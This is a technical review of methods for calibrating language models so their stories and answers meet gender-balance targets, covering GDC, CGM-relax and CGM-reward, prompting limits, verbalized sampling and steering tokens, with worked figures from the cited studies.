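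All of this describes the best possible distribution, which a real model may be unable to reproduce. Dymetman argues that when it can't, lowering β tends to concentrate the output on a few rewarded texts. Khalifa and colleagues saw such concentration when they rewarded GPT-2 for very positive text, even with a KL penalty. One sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples.

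### A separate constraint for each profession

A single constraint on all of a model's stories would allow complete stereotyping, because female nurses and male mechanics can cancel out in the average, as they do in some pronoun tests. The least-divergence rule doesn't prevent this, because it leaves a model that already meets the constraint unchanged.

An overall constraint can make a stereotype worse. Suppose a model writes the same number of stories about lawyers and nurses, and 18% of the lawyers and 90% of the nurses are women. Women then make up 54% of all the characters. The smallest change that brings this share to 50% uses one coefficient for both jobs, so the share of women falls from 90% to 86.5% among nurses and from 18% to 13.5% among lawyers.

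Smith and colleagues therefore set a separate constraint for each profession:

E[h(x) | prompt i] = 0 for every profession i

The vertical bar means that the average covers only the stories written in response to prompt i. Each profession gets its own coefficient, 0.758 for lawyers and −1.099 for nurses. If every profession meets its constraint, the model's stories about those professions are balanced overall, no matter how often users ask for each one.

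These constraints apply to prompts, and the study used one prompt for each profession. The formula doesn't guarantee the same balance for "attorney" or for a story with a different opening. This limit is useful when a request states the lawyer's gender, because the parity constraint then doesn't apply. Averaging can also hide an imbalance within a profession. If all the divorce lawyers were women and all the corporate lawyers were men, in equal numbers, the stories would still meet the constraint for lawyers. A developer could add constraints for each specialty, but would need enough stories about each to measure its gender balance.

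Constraints of this kind predate chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, applied them to programs that label photographs, a year before they published WinoBias. In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men, but the program identified only 16% of the cooks as men in new pictures. The team wanted the program to stop exaggerating the imbalance in its training data, so they set a constraint for each activity:

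b − 0.05 ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b + 0.05

Here b is the share of men in the training pictures of that activity. Checking the constraint requires labels for the whole collection, so the method labels every picture, finds the activities that fall outside their range, and adjusts the scores for "man" and "woman" in those activities. It then labels everything again, for up to 100 rounds. The adjustments play the same role as α, with a separate value for each constraint.

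On test pictures, this reduced the exaggeration by 40.5% for activities and by 47.5% for objects in a second collection, with almost no loss of accuracy. But unlike an invented lawyer, a person in a photograph usually has a gender that the label can get wrong, so forcing the totals to match could introduce mistakes. The method also often missed its targets. The number of activities that broke their constraint fell only from 149 to 102, and the share of men among the cooks rose from 16% to 20%, below the required minimum of 28%.

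## How is a model trained to meet such a constraint, and how close does it come?

The tilt formula describes the ideal distribution of stories, but a model's probabilities come from millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, which nobody can set by hand to produce the tilt. A developer has to train the model until its own texts have the right average. In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues used such training to raise the share of women in GPT-2's biographies from 7.4% to 36.7%, against a target of 50%. Smith and colleagues later removed up to 94% of the measured gender imbalance in children's stories written by a larger model, although their measure excludes every story in which the detector can't identify the character's gender.

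### Estimating the tilt from samples

Khalifa and colleagues tested their method, Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), on the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters), which they had fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies so that it would write similar ones. Before they applied GDC, only 7.4% of the model's biographies were about women. Women make up about 19% of the biographies on English Wikipedia, according to one count they cite, so the model seems to have amplified the imbalance.

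GDC first draws 20,000 biographies from the starting model. A biography's score h(x) is 1 if the gender detector labels it female and 0 otherwise. The method then looks for the coefficient α that brings the weighted share of women to the target:

weighted share = Σ w(x) h(x) / Σ w(x), where w(x) = e^(αh(x))

At 7.4%, about 1,480 of the 20,000 biographies are about women. If each of these biographies has a weight of 12.5, which corresponds to an α of 2.53, together they count about as much as the other 18,520. The search takes little compute because the program can reuse the same biographies for every value of α it tries.

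### Training the model towards the tilt

The coefficient specifies how much more probable each text should become, but the model still has to learn to write that way. GDC samples a large batch of texts and makes each one more probable in proportion to its weight:

weight = p(x) e^(αh(x)) / s(x)

Here p(x) is the text's probability under the starting model, and s(x) is its probability under whichever model generated the sample. At first, the starting model generates all the samples, so p and s cancel out. A biography of a woman then has a weight of 12.5, and any other biography has a weight of 1. In a batch of 1,000, the 74 biographies of women carry about as much weight as the other 926, so the model learns as if half the batch were about women.

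During training, GDC repeatedly estimates whether the new model is closer to the tilt than the model that generates the samples. If it is, the new model replaces the one generating samples. Texts about women then appear more often in the samples and have smaller weights, so each update depends less on a few heavily weighted texts. In tests that required every text to contain a particular word, this switch made training faster, especially when the word was rare.

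### Women in GPT-2's biographies

Khalifa and colleagues ran one experiment that required only that half the biographies be about women, and four that also required every biography to mention a particular kind of profession. They identified professions with word lists. The science list includes "chemist", "historian" and "student".

| Required profession | Women, before | Women, after | Required profession, before | Required profession, after |
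|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 36.7% | – | – |
| Sports | 7.4% | 31.9% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Art | 7.4% | 36.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Business and politics | 7.4% | 37.7% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Science | 7.4% | 28.8% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

The run without a required profession closed 69% of the gap between the starting share and the target. The paper's main text gives the final share as 35.6%, but its results table and appendix give 36.7%. The longest training run took about 72 hours on two GPUs.

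The science run did worst on both requirements, perhaps because it had so few examples to learn from. If gender and profession were independent in the starting model, only about 18 of 20,000 biographies would be about female scientists. The final 28.8% is a share of all the biographies in that run, including the quarter that didn't mention a science profession, so women made up at most 39% of the scientists, and possibly far fewer.

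The detector adds some uncertainty because it uses the percentage of a text's pronouns that are female, and the texts were only 40 tokens long. One printed example, about a philosopher named Edgar Yanowicz, contains no pronouns. A biography of a woman written the same way wouldn't count as female.

Part of the shortfall may come from the search for α. The search stopped once the squared difference between the weighted share and the target fell below 0.01, which allows an error of up to 10 percentage points. If the search began at zero, it could have stopped as soon as the weighted share passed 40%. The model would then have trained towards about 40%, and a result of 36.7% would be fairly close.

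Khalifa and colleagues suspect a more basic difficulty, that some constraints are hard to meet fully without moving far from the starting model. They collected 4,600 GPT-2 texts that contained the word "amazing" and fine-tuned the model on most of them in the ordinary way. The model was best at predicting unseen texts of this kind at a point in training when only 56% of its own output contained the word. More training raised that percentage, but the model also began to memorise its examples. A gender constraint may be easier to meet, because most biographies already contain a choice between "he" and "she", while few texts have an obvious place for "amazing".

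### The direction of the divergence

Khalifa and colleagues also measure the distance between the model and the target distribution in the opposite direction from Smith and colleagues. GDC minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(target, model), which averages over texts from the target distribution. Smith and colleagues' closest equivalent minimises the reverse divergence, KL(model, target), which averages over texts from the model. Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target exactly, but they penalise imperfect models differently. The table shows this difference for a target of 50% women, counting only the character's gender.

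| Women in the model's stories | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| 1% | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.1% | 2.761 | 0.685 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.693 |

The forward divergence grows without limit as women disappear from the model's texts, so it heavily penalizes a model for leaving out anything the target contains. The reverse divergence never exceeds 0.693 here, so it penalizes such gaps much less. It gives a larger penalty to a model that writes texts the target would almost never produce.

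Nobody can sample from the target directly, so GDC approximates the forward average with weighted texts, and a few large weights can make the updates erratic. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) compared four measures of distance on the same kind of biographies, requiring half to be about women and all to mention science. The other three measures all came closer to the target than the forward divergence, which GDC uses. The reverse divergence gave the best results, but its texts seemed less varied.

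Go and colleagues also tested a target that the model's architecture could represent, and the forward divergence still did considerably worse. Larger batches made its updates less erratic but didn't close the gap. This suggests that GDC's shortfall comes at least partly from its training procedure, not only from a limit on what the model can learn. However, Smith and colleagues put the reduction in constraint violation in that study at less than 50%, so changing the direction of the divergence isn't enough by itself.

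### CGM-relax: penalising the imbalance

Smith and colleagues call the task calibration, which means changing a model so that the average of a chosen property over its outputs equals a target. Their two methods share the name CGM, for "calibrating generative models". CGM-relax doesn't need an estimate of the tilt. It turns the constraint into a penalty and minimises:

loss = (E[h(x)] − t)² + λ KL(q, p)

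Here q is the model in training, p is the starting model, t is the target average score, and λ is the weight on q's distance from p. The scores are again −1 for a man, 0 for a neutral story and +1 for a woman, so parity means t = 0.

Because the loss is a compromise, even perfect training falls short of the target. For the lawyer stories, which start at 18% women, the best possible result is 37% women if λ is 1, 48% if λ is 0.1 and 49.8% if λ is 0.01. A smaller λ brings the balance closer to the target but changes the model more.

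The program has to estimate the average score from a limited number of stories, which makes the squared penalty too large on average. A perfectly balanced model will rarely write exactly 32 stories about women in a batch of 64, and squaring turns a chance surplus of either gender into a penalty. CGM-relax therefore subtracts the amount of error that chance should produce:

estimated penalty = (average score − t)² − (variance of the scores) / M

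M is the number of stories in the batch. With 36 women and 28 men, the average score is 0.125 and its square is 0.0156. The variance is 1, and dividing it by 64 also gives 0.0156, so the estimated penalty is zero. A split of 32 to 32 gives a slightly negative estimate, and over many batches these errors cancel out. Without the correction, the model could also reduce its penalty by writing more neutral stories, since scores of zero lower the variance.

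### CGM-reward: using the tilt as a score

CGM-reward begins like GDC, with samples from the starting model and an estimate of α. It then minimises the reverse divergence from the tilt, which, apart from a constant, is:

loss = KL(q, p) − E[αh(x)]

The training is ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the constraint determines the reward. In the lawyer example, where α is 0.758, the reward is 0.758 for a story about a woman and −0.758 for a story about a man.

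At each step, the program subtracts each story's contribution to the KL penalty from its reward and compares the result with the average for the other stories in the batch. Training makes stories with above-average results more probable and the rest less probable. Both CGM methods need only the detector's labels, so the detector can be a simple set of rules.

CGM-relax works much like a reward whose size changes during training. Its penalty pushes on each story as strongly as a reward with this coefficient would:

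current coefficient = −2 (E[h(x)] − t) / λ

When λ is 0.1, the CGM-relax coefficient for the lawyer stories starts at 12.8, about 17 times the value in CGM-reward. It shrinks as the stories become more balanced, but at 40% women it is still 4, which keeps pushing the share upwards. The coefficient in CGM-reward stays at 0.758 however far the model is from the target. This difference may be why CGM-relax came closer to parity in practice.

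To use CGM-relax, someone has to find a good value of λ, usually by training the model several times. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend trying CGM-reward first when computing time is limited.

### Children's stories from Gemma

Smith and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2 9B, the model that made only 18% of its lawyers women. They asked it to write a short story for a three-year-old and to use male and female characters with "roughly EQUAL PROBABILITIES". The gender instruction reduced the imbalance but left much of it in place, so the experiment measures how much training can add beyond that instruction. They don't specify whether the 18% was measured with or without it.

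A single set of additional parameters, called an adapter, was trained for eight professions together. It has 110 million parameters, a little over 1% of the full model. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 512 stories of up to 200 tokens each, 64 for each profession. The detector scored them, and the program updated the adapter using the sum of the eight losses. The whole run used about 102,000 stories and took six hours on one GPU.

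To measure the result, they generated 2,048 stories per profession and calculated:

imbalance = |men − women| / (men + women)

A profession scores 0 if its stories have equal numbers of female and male characters, and 1 if all the gendered characters have the same gender. The lawyer stories with 18% women score 0.64. Even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.02 on average, because a random sample rarely contains equal numbers of each.

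Smith and colleagues also trained the model using Khalifa and colleagues' forward divergence, with the same estimate of α and batch size. This removed about 81% of the average imbalance across the eight professions. CGM-reward did slightly better at the same distance from the starting model, and the difference was statistically significant. CGM-relax removed up to 94%, leaving less than a third as much imbalance as the forward divergence did. If those reductions applied equally to the lawyers, the share of women would rise from 18% to about 44% with the forward divergence and about 48% with CGM-relax.

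The comparison between the forward divergence and CGM-reward is cleaner because the two models moved equally far from the starting model. CGM-relax moved further and was tried with several values of λ, so its advantage partly reflects a different trade-off. Still, the forward divergence did better on Gemma than GDC did on GPT-2, which is further evidence that the GPT-2 result wasn't close to the limit.

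### Professions left out of the training

A developer can't train on every job title, so it matters whether the effect extends to professions left out of training. Smith and colleagues tested six such professions, using CGM-relax with a λ of 0.01. Four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced.

One possible reason is that the adapter learned a general preference for women along with the balance for each trained profession. Balancing the lawyers requires multiplying the odds of a woman by about 4.6. Applied in full to a held-out profession that was already 60% women, that change would raise the share to 87% and the imbalance from 0.20 to 0.74. The same change would balance a held-out profession with as few women as law. If this explanation is right, training on a mix of mostly male and mostly female professions might help, because the model would have to learn when to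 raise the share of women and when to lower it.

Six professions are too few to predict how often the effect will carry over. The tests also used the training prompt's wording, including the instruction about equal probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a user asked for a detective story about an attorney, or made the same request in Polish. A developer would have to include the professions that matter in the training, or at least test the model on them afterwards.

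### Stories that the detector can't classify

The imbalance score leaves out neutral stories, and the training constraint scores them as zero. A model can therefore appear balanced if the detector misses the gender of many characters.

The detector reads only the first sentence and the start of the second, and it uses a software package to guess gender from names. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is simple but consider it sufficient for a proof of concept.

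The printed examples show why this could matter. Before training, the doctor, the lawyer and the pilot are all called Ben, and the teacher is called Mary. After training with CGM-relax and a λ of 0.1, the doctor and the lawyer are both called Sam, the teacher is Ray and the pilot is Mia. The lawyer is first called "he" in the third sentence of the story, which the detector never reads, and the doctor is first called "he" in the fifth.

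Whether these stories count as neutral depends on how the software package classifies the name "Sam". If it labels the name "male" or "mostly male", the detector scores both stories correctly. If it treats the name as ambiguous, both score zero, even though Sam is clearly a man.

In the second case, a large imbalance could go unnoticed. Suppose 100 stories contain 20 lawyers called Ben, 20 called Mary and 60 called Sam who are later referred to as "he". The measured imbalance is zero, but 80 of the lawyers are men. We would expect a change like the one from Ben to Sam if training had exploited this loophole. If both names counted as male, an exact tilt would keep the ratio of Sams to Bens the same. But two stories are too few to rule out that the model chose Sam by chance.

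Running a better detector on the existing stories would answer the question. The detector would need to track the named character through the whole story and count neutral characters separately.

The only direct follow-up from 2026 addresses a more general version of this problem. Diamant and Trippe (2026), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*, point out that CGM-relax can't distinguish between distributions that have the same average. Their new method, kCGM, compares whole distributions using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If we treat female, male and neutral as three separate labels, one simple version of this measure is:

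MMD² = Σ (share of label g − target share of label g)²

Suppose the target is 45% women, 45% men and 10% neutral stories. A model that writes only neutral stories has the right average score of zero, but its squared MMD is 1.215, so training would push it away from that solution. With only three labels, however, CGM-relax can enforce the same target by constraining two of the shares. The new method is more useful for properties with many possible values.

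Diamant and Trippe tested kCGM on models that generate molecules, proteins and DNA, and it came closer to the targets than CGM-relax in all three. A better way of reducing noise in the updates also considerably improved CGM-relax on molecules. The same change might help with stories too, but they didn't test it on text.

### How much the model changes

Smith and colleagues measured the distance from the starting model by adding the KL divergences in both directions. Even with the smallest λ, this distance averaged less than 1.7 nats. They converted this to less than 0.01 nats per token, but averaging over 200 tokens can understate the change, because a single token, the character's name, can determine their gender in these stories.

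The exact tilt, which reaches parity with the least possible change, is a more useful comparison. Its combined divergence is 0.49 nats for the lawyer stories and 1.33 nats for a profession that starts at 5% women. Without the starting share of women in all eight professions, we can't tell how much of the 1.7 nats was necessary and how much came from other changes to the stories.

Smith and colleagues report no loss of story quality, based on examples. They print four from before training and four from after, all simple and readable. This suggests that training did no obvious damage, but it would not reveal a subtler loss, such as less varied plots or characters. A developer would also want to test the model on unrelated tasks, because an adapter, while switched on, can affect any answer the model gives.

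In a related experiment that did show damage, Smith and colleagues used CGM-relax to make an image model generate six kinds of wild animal equally often. The distance from an even split fell by about two-thirds, but roughly 8% of the pictures showed no animal from the requested group, and some blended several animals. CGM-reward kept the model close to its starting point but failed to reduce the imbalance. These results don't transfer directly to language models, but they show that individual outputs can get worse even as the overall mix moves closer to the target.

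### Rare outcomes and many constraints

All these methods learn from the texts a model writes, so they struggle when one gender almost never appears. When every story in a batch is about a man, training has no story about a woman to make more probable. If 1% of a model's carpenters are women, a batch of 64 stories about carpenters has a 53% chance of containing no women, and at 0.1% the chance is 94%.

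Smith and colleagues examined this in simulations with a small artificial model that generates numbers instead of text. They tried to halve the probability of a rare outcome, using batches of 100. Both CGM methods removed 80% to 90% of the error when the outcome started at one in 100, but only about half when it started at one in 1,000. In another simulation, they tried to raise the probability of a rare outcome to 80%, which is closer to the problem with carpenters. This worked well when the starting rate was at least one in 1,000. Below that, CGM-reward had no effect, while CGM-relax sometimes nearly reached the best solution and sometimes had no effect, depending on whether enough rare samples happened to appear.

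Larger batches would help, as would an instruction that makes women more common in the model's outputs before training begins. The balance instruction in the Gemma prompt may have done this.

Having many constraints can also be a problem. In simulations, CGM-reward worked well with fewer than 10 constraints on the same output. With more than 30, it usually couldn't estimate the tilt, because no reweighting of the available samples met all the targets at once. CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints, but the unnecessary change to the model grew as constraints were added.

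This limit matters less for a long list of professions, because the program can estimate each profession's coefficient separately. It would matter if a developer wanted every lawyer story to count towards targets for many traits, such as gender, age, ethnicity and seniority.

Long lists of professions slow training. With 64 stories each, 300 professions would require 19,200 stories per step instead of 512. At the same speed, the six-hour run would take more than nine days. A developer could instead train on a random selection of professions at each step, much as Go and colleagues do in a method for training on many different prompts, but each profession would then receive fewer updates.

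When a model's output extremely rarely includes one gender in a profession, such as female carpenters, it may be easier to specify the gender in the request than to rely on chance. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) fine-tunes two small Llama 3.2 models to write short biographies from requests that include the person's gender. A program can then produce an even split, or 75% of one gender and 25% of the other, by choosing how often to request each.

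Adding to the prompt requires control over every request and a way to recognise when the user has left gender open. It may also change how the stories portray people, as the Olmo 3 results suggest. A calibrated model doesn't need this addition, so a developer can release it for others to use. However, its balance is only as reliable as the detector and the list of professions used in training.

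## Can prompts, preference training or steering tokens reach the same target?

A publisher that wants women in half of its stories about lawyers could ask the model for that. An instruction is much easier to use than the training described in the previous section, which requires access to the model's parameters and a reliable gender detector. But instructions often miss the target, because a model can describe a 50-50 split correctly and still make the same choice in nearly every conversation. Some simpler kinds of training come close to a target in short answers or test sentences, but nobody has shown that they balance a model's stories.

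### Asking for a share of women

The most encouraging early result came from Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They gave Anthropic's chat models Winogender sentences with a gap for the pronoun and recorded the probabilities of "his", "her" and "their". Across 60 jobs, they calculated the correlation between the probability of the female pronoun and women's share of each job in American labour statistics.

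Without any instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 for models of every size. An instruction to avoid gender stereotypes brought it close to zero for the largest model, if the model first wrote out how it would follow the instruction. When the prompt stated the percentages for each job, such as a 90% chance of a female pronoun for a nurse, the correlation rose to nearly 1.

A correlation of zero isn't the same as parity. The model reached zero correlation mainly by using "their", and it divided the remaining probability about equally between "his" and "her". A correlation of 1 is possible even when the model's shares differ from labour statistics. If the real shares in three jobs were 10%, 50% and 90%, a model with shares of 40%, 50% and 60% would still have a correlation of 1. In the actual results, the model's probabilities did roughly follow the real shares.

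The result may not carry over to newer models. The model had gone through only 50 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Ganguli and colleagues found that further steps tended to move all the probability to either the male or the female pronoun. They also measured the probability of a single word rather than having the model write texts.

### Why separate conversations miss the target

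If a model makes the lawyer a woman with probability q in each new conversation, the share of women over many conversations approaches q, whatever the target t is. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, divide the error into two parts, which for a gender share are roughly:

error after N conversations = |q − t| + chance error proportional to 1/√N

Running more conversations reduces only the chance error. Within one conversation, a model can make up for an imbalance, for example by making the next lawyer a woman after three stories about men. In separate conversations, it has no access to its earlier choices, so the instruction works only if it changes q to 0.5, making "she" and "he" equally likely each time.

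Zhao, Du and Wang tested this with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They requested 1,000 random draws from each of 15 distributions, either all in one answer or one per conversation. One distribution resembles a gender target, because it has two outcomes and one should occur 70% of the time. Three models passed a statistical test on it when they gave all the draws in one answer. With separate conversations, only one model passed, and no model passed on any of the other 14 distributions.

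Six models also wrote descriptions of a person in a coat, for use with an image generator. The prompt specified 49.5% men and 50.5% women, along with targets for ethnicity, height and coat colour. Across 1,000 separate conversations, the share of men was 75.0% for GPT-4o, 60.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 31.7% for Llama 3.3, 29.3% for Qwen3, 21.3% for GPT-OSS and 2.8% for Llama 4 Scout.

The main problem is sampling from the target distribution, rather than understanding it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, with one choice per conversation. It chose A in all 200 conversations. When they reversed the percentages, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

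The team tried eight prompts that asked for a single choice, including one with step-by-step reasoning. They measured error as total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the difference between the observed share and the target. The average error over five tasks was between 0.43 and 0.52 for these eight prompts. It was 0.03 for two prompts that asked for the whole distribution at once, as probabilities or as a list of examples.

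A higher temperature can't realistically solve this. On some targets, the raw scores of the two likeliest answers differed by more than 14. To turn a difference of 14 into a 70-30 split, the temperature τ has to satisfy:

14/τ = ln(70/30) = 0.85

This gives a temperature of about 17, while the highest setting OpenAI allows is 2.

Telling the model to make its own random choice doesn't help much either. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of conversations. Suppose a publisher told it to pick such a number and write about a woman if the number was 50 or lower. If it picked numbers the same way, at least 78% of the stories would be about women.

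Post-training usually makes models worse at matching a target distribution. On a fair coin, which is equivalent to a parity target, post-training raised the error of Llama 3.1 8B from 5 percentage points to 41 and that of Mistral 7B from 11 to 34. It sometimes helps, as on a 70-30 target, where it cut Llama's error from 15 points to 2. But in OLMo 2, the average error over five targets rose at every stage, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. This fits the loss of balance that Ganguli and colleagues saw with more reinforcement learning.

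The same weakness affects simulated surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as invented Americans and repeated some questions 50 times for the same person. In 57% of these cases, all 50 answers were identical. Randomly varying the order of the answer options, the wording and the position of the person's description reduced the error in the overall results, compared with a real survey, from 0.46 to 0.36. Asking the model directly for the overall distribution of answers reduced it to 0.22. Random changes of wording might also add variety to the genders a model assigns to a publisher's lawyers, but they wouldn't move the proportions toward a chosen target.

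A more dependable option is to have an ordinary program draw the gender at random and add it to the request, as *Equalized Generative Treatment* does. A model that can run code could draw it with a random number generator. Zhao, Du and Wang likewise conclude that applications that need statistical guarantees should use external tools.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gets more varied text from a model by using its ability to describe a distribution. The user asks for five stories and a probability for each, instead of one story.

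They trace the lack of variety partly to the people who rate answers for preference training, who tend to prefer familiar text. In their mathematical model, the reward for a text x is:

r(x) = u(x) + a ln p(x)

Here u is the text's real usefulness, p is its probability under the pretrained checkpoint, and a is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then leads to a distribution proportional to:

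p(x)^γ e^(u(x)/β), where γ = 1 + a/β

If a story about a man and a story about a woman are equally useful, only the first factor affects their odds. With γ = 2, odds of three to one in the pretrained checkpoint become nine to one, as they would if the temperature were halved. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates a at 0.57 and 0.65, using two pretrained models and 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The positive values support the explanation, although they come from general requests rather than stories about workers.

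In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for a single text. But it only partly helps meet a gender target, because it is designed to recover the variety of the pretrained checkpoint rather than produce a chosen gender share. The pretrained checkpoint of Olmo 3, for example, already overrepresented women in most jobs. The user also has to choose one of the five stories using a source of chance outside the model, because always taking the first could bring back the original pattern.

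Some of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 87% with verbalized sampling and 93% with the plain request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 94% and 92%. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists another prompting remedy, which adds random character strings as a source of randomness.

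### Steering tokens

Jiang and colleagues train the model to make the random choice before it starts writing. They assign one "steering token" to each gender, using "0" and "1" in their main experiments. The model then produces an answer in two steps:

1. It calculates the probabilities of the two steering tokens, ignoring all other tokens, and draws one of them.
2. It adds the token to the prompt and writes an answer that should match that gender.

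Under a parity target, each token should have a probability of 0.5. The training loss has one part for each step:

loss = L_KL + L_KTO

L_KL is the KL divergence of the token probabilities from the target:

L_KL = Σ t_g ln(t_g/P_g)

Here t_g is the target share for gender g, and P_g is the probability of its token. The divergence has the same direction as the one Khalifa and colleagues minimise, but it covers two tokens instead of all possible texts, so the program can calculate it exactly without generating samples.

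L_KTO is meant to make the text match the token. It comes from Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that labels each answer desirable or undesirable. Let R be the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since the start of this training. KTO gives the answer a value between 0 and 1:

value = σ(β(R − z)) if the answer is desirable

value = σ(β(z − R)) if the answer is undesirable

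Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), z measures how far the model has moved overall, and β controls how sensitive the value is to R. Training raises these values, which makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable. For a target of 99% men, 99 of every 100 desirable answers are about men. Each desirable answer comes with an undesirable one that has the other gender and the other token.

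The study covers 25 British and 14 American jobs and four Qwen and Llama models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the main test, the models answered 100 wordings of the question "What is the gender of the [occupation]?" for each job. The error is the difference between the observed share and the target, averaged over the jobs. The table gives the errors for Qwen2.5-7B on the British jobs, and its last column gives results from a separate story test.

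| Method | Parity, direct question | Labour statistics, direct question | Parity, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.308 | 0.132 | 0.34 |
| Prompt that states the percentages | 0.331 | 0.209 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples | 0.080 | 0.144 | 0.34 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.31 |
| Steering tokens | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.34 |

An error of 0.308 under the parity target corresponds to an average split of about 81 to 19, with either gender in the majority. With 100 answers per job, even a perfectly balanced model would have an error of about 0.04 by chance, so the 0.046 for steering tokens is close to the lowest error this test can measure.

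The prompt that stated the percentages tended to increase the error. It reduced the error in only five of 16 comparisons across all four models, both countries and both targets.

This example also favours steering tokens, but across the four models and two countries, ordinary fine-tuning had the lower parity error in four of eight comparisons. On labour statistics, steering tokens had the lower error in seven of eight. Ordinary fine-tuning needs only example answers in the target proportions, so it may be the better first choice for parity.

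The part of the loss that controls the token probabilities had the larger effect. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B's parity error on British jobs was 0.50. Removing only the KTO part left the error at 0.04, about the same as with both parts. The KTO part mattered more for American labour statistics, where removing it raised the error from 0.09 to 0.28.

### Why preference training collapses

DPO had a parity error of 0.500 for all four models in both countries. This error occurs when every answer about a job gives the same gender, which is how Jiang and colleagues interpret the result. The formula would also give 0.500 if none of the answers stated a gender and the scoring counted them as neither male nor female, so the number alone doesn't prove that the model chose one gender every time.

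They explain the failure by saying that preference training pushes a model towards a single best answer. DPO's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a share f of the training pairs prefers an answer about a woman and a share m prefers one about a man. With unlimited data and perfect training, DPO would give:

odds of a woman afterwards = odds beforehand × (f/m)^(1/β)

Here β limits how far training moves the model, and 0.1 is a common value. If the odds start even and 60% of the pairs prefer women, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to one. The model would therefore choose women in about 98% of its answers, not the target of 60%.

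However, this can't explain the parity result. With equal numbers of pairs preferring women and men, f/m is 1, so perfect training would leave the odds unchanged. One possible cause is that DPO corrects an imbalance only weakly. If the model starts at even odds and β is 0.1, making women 20 times as likely as men raises the average loss on balanced pairs by less than 2%. Random variation during training could therefore move the model far from parity.

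### Jobs and stories outside the training

The main test uses the same 39 jobs as training, worded differently, so it can't show whether the effect carries over to other jobs. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on the British jobs and tested them on the American ones. They count 39 distinct roles across the two lists, so no job should appear in both, though some may be similar.

| Model | Parity error with steering tokens | Parity error with ordinary fine-tuning |
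|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.050 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.061 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.120 | 0.085 |

Steering tokens and ordinary fine-tuning both generalized to some extent, with steering tokens doing better on the Qwen models and fine-tuning on the Llama models. The test questions were all still direct questions about gender, which users seldom ask.

In the story test, the models wrote about a day in a worker's life, and a larger Qwen model labelled the worker's gender. Steering tokens changed the parity error by at most 0.01 for any model in either country. They can still influence a story, since they made sentiment more even, reducing the sentiment error from 0.30 to 0.13 for the smaller Qwen model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing association between a job and a gender is harder to override in longer texts.

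The two-step design suggests where to look for the problem. If the model draws each token half the time, then:

share of women = ½ × share after the female token + ½ × share after the male token

If the model ignores the token and writes about women in 84% of the stories after either one, the overall share stays at 84%. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that short answers closely follow the token. Counting the stories about women separately for each token would show whether stories follow it too.

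The scoring may also affect the story results. If the labelling model left some workers without a gender, a balanced set of 16 stories about women, 16 about men and 68 neutral ones would still have an error of 0.34. CGM did reduce the measured imbalance in stories, perhaps because Smith and colleagues trained it on complete stories. However, differences in models, prompts and detectors rule out a direct comparison.

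Steering tokens did little damage to Qwen2.5-7B's other abilities. After training on British labour statistics, its score on a mathematics test fell from 81.4 to 81.1, and its instruction-following score fell from 67.6 to 65.2.

### Training on short sentences

Shrestha and Srinivasan train models on template sentences such as "My mother works as a nurse" and "My father works as a nurse". They convert a model's scores for these sentences into shares of women and men, then train the model to reduce the KL divergence between those shares and a target. The target can be parity or American labour statistics.

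Their test for held-out professions is stricter than the one for steering tokens. Of 225 professions, they used 146 for training, 34 for choosing settings and 45 for the final test, which also used different sentence templates. For the labour-statistics target, they sorted the professions into mostly male, mostly female and balanced groups. They divided each group's loss by its running average so that the group furthest from the target wouldn't dominate training.

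The method was applied to three older models of the BERT family, which fill gaps in sentences and don't write whole texts. Training towards parity removed more than 99% of the measured deviation in all three. When the target was labour statistics, the main version of the method removed 60% to 67%.

Parity has an unusual meaning in this part of the study. The score for a gendered word compares its probability when the job is visible with its probability when the job is hidden:

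association = ln[P(word | job) / P(word)]

Suppose a model chooses "she" 30% of the time and "he" 70% when the job is hidden. If it keeps those percentages for every job, both words have an association of zero, and the method records equal shares. The training therefore removes the link between jobs and genders but can leave a general preference for men. This is closer to demographic parity than to the parity target.

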